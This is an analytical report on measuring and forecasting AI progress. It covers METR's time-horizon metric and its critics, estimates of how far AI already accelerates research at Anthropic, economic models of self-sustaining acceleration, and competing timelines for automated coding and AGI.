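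A more serious complaint is that a 50% success rate is a poor standard for work that nobody checks. According to a comment on Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones can accept half the runs failing, but that would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Such a company might need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

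METR replies that it can't measure such high reliability well. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to time people on. For example, if the curve fitted to the August 2025 figures for GPT-5 held that far out, the model's 99% horizon would be only about 30 seconds. One faulty task could also change the result considerably.

METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher reliability. If so, with GPT-5's β and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would reach it almost two and a half years after the 50% horizon. The nine-month figure is a reasonable estimate because METR has measured both horizons, but the longer delay depends on the curve's shape where there is almost no data. These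 delays make the 50% horizon a poor guide to when companies can stop checking an agent's work.

### Software tasks and other work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark isn't designed well enough to justify the importance people attach to it, and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts much of his description of the tasks. Nearly all of them are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR's first paper already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

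The human times also come from people METR hires who have never seen the task before. An employee who knows a company's code could often do the same job faster. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A model that matches a freelancer on a well-defined assignment may be much further from replacing the employee who wrote the assignment.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A headline claim that AI can do a week's work therefore applies to one fairly narrow kind of work. Evidence from real workplaces also suggests caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as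 those OpenAI found on its own research work.

In some fields the method may not work at all. It depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI, but when METR tried it on questions about videos, human time did little to predict whether models would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian also cite research by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers could still calculate a horizon in hours for those fields, but a model that reached it might fail at many shorter tasks and succeed at many longer ones.

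### The shortage of long tasks

In February, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer tasks, which are expensive to make. To time four people on a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and if three of them give up, it has one usable result. Long projects are also less likely to be self-contained, because people doing them normally ask colleagues questions and change the goal as they learn more.

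METR therefore estimates the times for most long tasks, and errors in those estimates could affect both the trend and the latest horizon. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in about 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks were twice the true length, the real horizon in February 2026 would be six hours and the doubling time would be 5.2 months. The trend would be noticeably slower, but most of the growth would remain.

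Nguyen and Fithian thought in October 2026 that it would be difficult to extend the benchmark beyond its longest tasks, of about 30 hours, but METR's new collection did so a month later. Their deeper concern still applies. Going from a 50-hour task to a 100-hour task may not increase the difficulty by the same amount as going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task. If very long tasks mostly require more of the same kind of work as shorter ones, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the models. Horizons could also stall if long tasks require an ability that shorter ones don't test, such as learning from weeks of experience.

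### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked this assumption using METR's existing data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data, using the same curve for all the models. In a second version, they also let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and accounted for models' tendency to succeed or fail on related tasks together.

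Their curve is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that a typical 30-minute task in the collection is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical two-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

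The statisticians tested the new curves by fitting them to some of the tasks and using them to predict success on the others. Both of their versions beat a refined form of METR's method on all 12 combinations of four kinds of score and three ways of weighting the tasks, although much of the advantage came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the corrected horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval.

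This weakens claims about how fast AI improved around the time of GPT-4, when the leading models were in that range. It matters less for models from 2025 onward, whose horizons are well past 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts AI success on METR's software tasks as a whole.

The two statisticians' method also gives each model a general ability score, which is not in units of time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the statisticians' own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be an accurate record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. None of this answers Witkin's criticism, because the statisticians assumed that the tasks represent real work and that the human times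 are sound.

### How much errors in the human times matter

The second of those assumptions is that the human time for each task is exact, although METR's figure may rest on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, calculated how this uncertainty affects the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

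If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the trend still takes the same number of months to double. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend.

Leaving out failed attempts is one source of such errors. METR averages only the successful times, so if one person finishes in five hours and another gives up after ten, the task counts as five hours long. ErnestScribbler estimated that taking failures into account would raise horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the second well enough to say which is larger.

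The testing software also makes some difference. When METR changed systems for its January 2026 version, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. These changes were within the margins of error, so a 30% difference between two models' horizons is probably too small to justify ranking them in a news story.

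The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people. A typical professional would then need longer for those tasks than METR's figures suggest, and horizons measured against that person would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

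## How far AI already speeds up AI research

The trends described so far come from years in which people did most of the work of improving AI. If AI takes over a large part of that work, progress could be faster than those trends suggest. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If it doubled every two months, it would grow 64-fold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions some economic models with a much larger effect, in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The forecasts with the earliest dates for wide autonomy depend heavily on this effect, so how much AI already speeds up AI research matters more to them than the slope of any past trend.

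Recent trends may already include some of AI's help, so anyone who takes the fastest recent doubling time and adds a further speedup from AI could be counting the same help twice.

### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

A claim that AI makes research "four times faster" can refer to one person's tasks, a team's projects or the rate at which models improve. Even a large speedup in coding may make models improve only very slightly faster.

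Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. The team's typical project used to take ten weeks, with four weeks of work by people and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run. The people's work shrinks to 2.2 weeks, but the experiments take as long as before, so the project now takes 8.2 weeks, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

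Progress in the models themselves speeds up by even less, because better algorithms are only one source of it. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms have added about 0.30 a year to the leading models' capability score, and extra training compute about 0.27. If algorithms improved 1.22 times as fast and compute grew as before, the yearly gain would rise from 0.57 to about 0.64. Coding ten times faster would therefore speed up progress by only 12%, and instant coding by 13%. A team with spare chips could speed up progress more by running more experiments at once.

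Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a stricter measure of help to researchers, called "serial labor acceleration". At a value of 4, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having its technical staff do four hours of work every hour without them. The speedup has to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. This measures labor, whereas METR's "AI R&D acceleration" measures how many times faster capabilities advance than they did in an earlier period.

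### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

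Researchers disagree about how much the growth in code overstates the gain in productivity. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive. METR's *Notes*, which summarize Kwa's argument, also report, as a reason for caution, that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes to real software that passed the automatic tests.

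Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing gains in output from AI. In November 2025, heavy users gave a median estimate of twice their normal output, according to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong. The median was four times in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams, and by autumn informal reports had reached about 12 times. These figures don't form a reliable trend, because the people and questions changed. Anthropic expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than four, and Redwood Research thought a serial labor acceleration of 4 very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions.

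People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting this as four years of saved labor exaggerates its value, because Anthropic had not thought the job worth four years of an engineer's time.

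A fixed test avoids some of these problems. With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to make a small AI training program run faster without failing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results show a large change between models on identical work. But the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster.

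OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had been instrumental in creating itself, as *The Recursive Loop* recounts. A later OpenAI chart, reproduced by Willison, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, which would be roughly $150,000 over a working year. The researchers clearly find agents worth running, but the chart can't show how much sooner OpenAI's next model will arrive because of them.

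### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

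Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main public results:

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
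|---|---|
| Overall judgment of the speedup | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

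The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from internal models that the public has never used. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. A single jump no longer explains the scores once the internal models are included.

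METR gave two possible reasons why the speedup was smaller across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the blogger nostalgebraist is right that large-scale reinforcement learning improved OpenAI's models in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, then part of Anthropic's gain was catching up, which would be another reason. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

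It is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other changes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. METR acknowledges that the 80% figure is a guess. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause.

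Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that an important part of the argument is missing, but they can't judge whether that part is sound.

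METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny adds that METR knows it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

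According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These low expectations make wishful reading of the data less likely, but they don't correct for nearly saturated benchmarks or an unusually slow reference period. The public evidence alone supports at most the conclusion that Anthropic's scores are rising faster than before, and how much faster depends considerably on the method.

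### Anthropic's own estimate

In its public statement of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found an overall speedup above two plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

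The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but a doubling matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic meets when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

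In its stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In the earlier example, doubling the yearly gain of 0.57 brings it to 1.14. If compute still contributes 0.27, algorithms must contribute 0.87, which is 2.9 times their previous 0.30. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 by similar reasoning, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

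Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally and can partly replace each other:

pace of discovery = √(research labor × experimental compute)

With compute unchanged, discovering algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Keeping up that pace takes still more labor as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase. This is like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same increase through hiring alone, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times the work of one person.

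The figure of 10 is close to the staff's informal estimate of 12, but the agreement is weak support for either, because almost any figure the staff might have reported would have fallen within the range implied by METR's estimates. Under the same assumptions, and without the extra allowance for harder ideas, METR's low estimate of 1.3 would require about 2.5 times as much labor, and its high estimate of 3 would require about 23 times as much.

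### When faster research speeds itself up

Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from a slight feedback effect to AI that designs its successors without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and METR researchers, therefore avoids the term and instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even though the human workforce and the supply of chips stay the same.

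The outcome depends first on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists summarize this in a number called r:

doublings of software efficiency = r × doublings of research effort

Software efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency. If doubling the total research effort makes software four times as efficient, r is 2. If it takes four times the effort to double efficiency, r is 0.5.

Suppose that AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, that each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as much AI research, and that the first doubling takes four months.

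| r | Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Effort available | Length of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4, 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 4 months each |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 4, 8, 16 and 32 months |

When r is 2, AI's research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of further progress, and software becomes 16 times as efficient in about ten months. The same improvement takes five years when r is 0.5, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. Some limit, such as a maximum possible efficiency, would also have to stop the acceleration when r is 2, because the formula would otherwise produce infinitely many doublings in under 14 months.

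Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times research effort has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If effort has tripled each year, it has doubled about 1.6 times a year. Published estimates of annual efficiency gains range from 2.5-fold, for pretraining alone at frontier scale, to tenfold, for the whole development process. These imply an r between about 0.8 and 2.1, so the available data don't show whether r is above or below 1.

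AI currently does only part of the research work, so acceleration also depends on how much software efficiency raises AI's capability and how much greater capability increases research effort. Acceleration sustains itself only if r multiplied by the strength of both effects exceeds 1. With an r of 1.6, for example, each doubling of efficiency would have to produce at least 0.63 of a doubling in research effort. If people remained essential and it produced only 0.4 of a doubling, the product would be 0.64 and each round of improvement would have a weaker effect than the last.

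Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the whole chain. They calculate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research productivity by at least 15%, whereas reports from AI engineers imply about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At the index's recent growth of 14 points a year, 9% per point makes research about 3.3 times as productive each year, while the threshold would require about sevenfold growth. Their estimate predates METR's assessment and relies on the same kind of self-reports that METR has criticized. They also find that the effect has been growing, so a figure that was below the threshold in September could have risen above it soon afterward.

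*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above a threshold of 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below it they fade. The paper shows that progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is therefore consistent with a number above or below 1. A one-time improvement in tools could double the pace without making the next doubling any easier.

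### Do experiments need too much compute?

Computing power limits how much AI can speed up AI research. AI can write many experiments in an afternoon, but running them still takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

How much limited compute slows research depends on whether labor can replace it. Suppose AI multiplies the supply of research labor by 100 while experimental compute stays the same. Under Cotra's square-root formula, discovery becomes ten times as fast. If labor and experiments are instead consecutive steps that each initially take half the time, discovery always stays less than twice as fast as before, no matter how much labor AI adds.

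There is little evidence to decide between these cases. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of a standard economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version implied that labor could readily replace compute. The other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments have become, implied that it could not. Four companies and ten years are too little data to choose between the two versions, particularly since cheap AI labor hardly existed in that period.

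Those who still expect acceleration argue that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. They also argue that AI can prevent wasted runs by catching bugs beforehand and choosing experiments more carefully. These arguments are reasonable for small experiments but weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale, which a developer may have to test in a long and expensive run.

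More capable AI also brings in revenue that developers can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with technological feedback. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company has achieved, and the economic feedback is slow because a large data center takes about two years to build.

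METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding carries some weight because METR's staff saw internal data that outside economists lack, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also covers only a year. Companies could use their existing chips efficiently enough to keep accelerating through 2027 and still run short of chips later.

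The speedup could also end because AI improves some parts of model development much more than others. If two steps in a training process each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that step can never make the whole process twice as efficient. Some steps also have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI gets better at the remaining steps.

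### Choosing what to research

The remaining steps may be those that need judgment, such as choosing a problem to study, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up on an approach. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon do so.

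Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgment using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only what came before and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

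Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still informative because the models faced the same cases, but models that usually beat researchers only when the researchers choose badly are far from ready to direct a laboratory. METR's finding that models struggle to design useful evaluations supports this conclusion.

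Anthropic replies that brilliant ideas are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

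Even if people must keep making the important choices, AI could speed up their research considerably. If choosing directions made up 8% of a researcher's former workload and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could do 12.5 times as much research. This would require enough compute for all the extra projects, and the researcher's choices couldn't get worse as their number grew. Anthropic already reports that its staff generate far more ideas than they can pursue.

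Judgment may be another skill that models lack for a while and then learn, as Anthropic suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe a different possibility, in which AI becomes superhuman at improving algorithms but stays weak at work whose results are hard to check. Because the feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI, it could accelerate for some time and raise benchmark scores very quickly while agents remained poor at running a hiring process or managing a long client project. In that July discussion of the economic model, METR (2026) did not find the evidence for this or any other limit overwhelming, and its researchers could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

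## Forecasts of when much wider autonomy will arrive

In 2026, some forecasters gave even odds that AI would do nearly all cognitive work within about a year, while others did not expect this until after 2050. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. But forecasters are also often predicting different events, so their forecasts conflict less than the dates alone suggest.

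### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts three main milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point while people still chose every experiment. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose experiments, well enough for the company to prefer it to the best human researchers. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Kokotajlo and colleagues also call "AGI", is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including ones the other two milestones don't require, such as running a hiring process.

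AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that, unaided, can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as plumbing. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same term for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, a definition that excludes physical work and doesn't require the AI to be cheaper.

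The Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a third definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labor. This system would need less skill than TED-AI, which has to match the best experts, but it would have to be on sale within that cost limit.

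AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. It asked some researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. That 69-year gap is larger than most gaps between rival groups of forecasters. Yet an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people might keep even if machines could do every part of them. Others may not have thought about the question carefully.

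### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest way to get a date is to extend METR's trend until it reaches some chosen length of task. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed is:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November 2026, it would reach one month in about 12 months, by spring 2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, that would take about 24 months, until spring 2028.

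This calculation assumes the starting figure is right, although METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The bottom of METR's interval, 8.5 hours, would give 15 to 30 months, and the top, 55 hours, would give six to 11 months. Starting from the working week reported for the best models in November gives mid-2027 at the faster rate and early 2028 at the slower one. The two starting points roughly agree but come from different sets of tasks.

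A straight extrapolation also assumes the doubling time stays constant. Slower growth in computing power would lengthen it, and AI's help with research would shorten it. The extrapolation includes no estimate of which effect will be larger.

Even if both assumptions hold, the forecast date applies only to well-specified software work at 50% reliability. At GPT-5's slope, an 80% horizon of the same length would come nine to 17 months later. Other kinds of work may be further behind. The 33-fold gap that Ramez Naam found for OpenAI's own research work is five doublings, which would add a year and a half at the faster rate or three years at the slower one.

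### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model projects the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder would need. Unlike a straight-line projection, the model includes feedback from AI progress. As AI takes over more of the coding and research, algorithms improve faster, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would need it as well as fast coding.

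Nobody can measure how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, since none exists. The forecasters first estimated it from METR's time horizons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's central guess was that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The best measured 80% horizon was then 1.5 hours, more than ten doublings short. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as he estimated, it would reach 2,000 hours in autumn 2029. His median forecast was mid-2028, meaning he thought an Automated Coder was as likely as not to exist by then. This date is earlier mainly because the model includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

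Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four after METR revised its task collection and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, the shorter horizon brings the forecast forward by about six months, and the faster doubling brings it forward by more than a year over the remaining doublings. The doubling time was based on measurements, but the required horizon was a personal judgment, and a reasonable person could have left it at three years.

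By August the group itself said this approach had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether each doubling should be easier than the last, and their answers can lead to very different dates.

The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extend the growth of uplift minus 1:

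months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on the current uplift, and the evidence on that conflicts. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Those figures move the date to between May 2029 and spring 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in a survey, and their answers over time implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. With both of those figures, the same formula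 gives a date of May 2027.

Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue produced similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three measures rose with the success of the same coding agents at a few companies, and the forecasts otherwise used the same model.

### Most likely year and median

The group's August forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed widely, even though all of them assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

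| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' early dates are close together, but their late dates are 40 years apart. Much wider autonomy could arrive only a few years earlier than a 2029 forecast, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades. The most likely single year therefore tends to be earlier than the median.

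The difference between a most likely year and a median caused much of the confusion over the group's best-known work. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, within 2027. They explained in a later note that 2027 was their most likely year when they published the scenario and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put Kokotajlo's median for this rapid takeoff at 2028 and those of his co-authors in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

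Another way to set a date is to compare the scenario's pace with actual progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. If that pace continued, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later unless AI's contribution to progress made up for it.

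### The November revision

In November 2026, the whole group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

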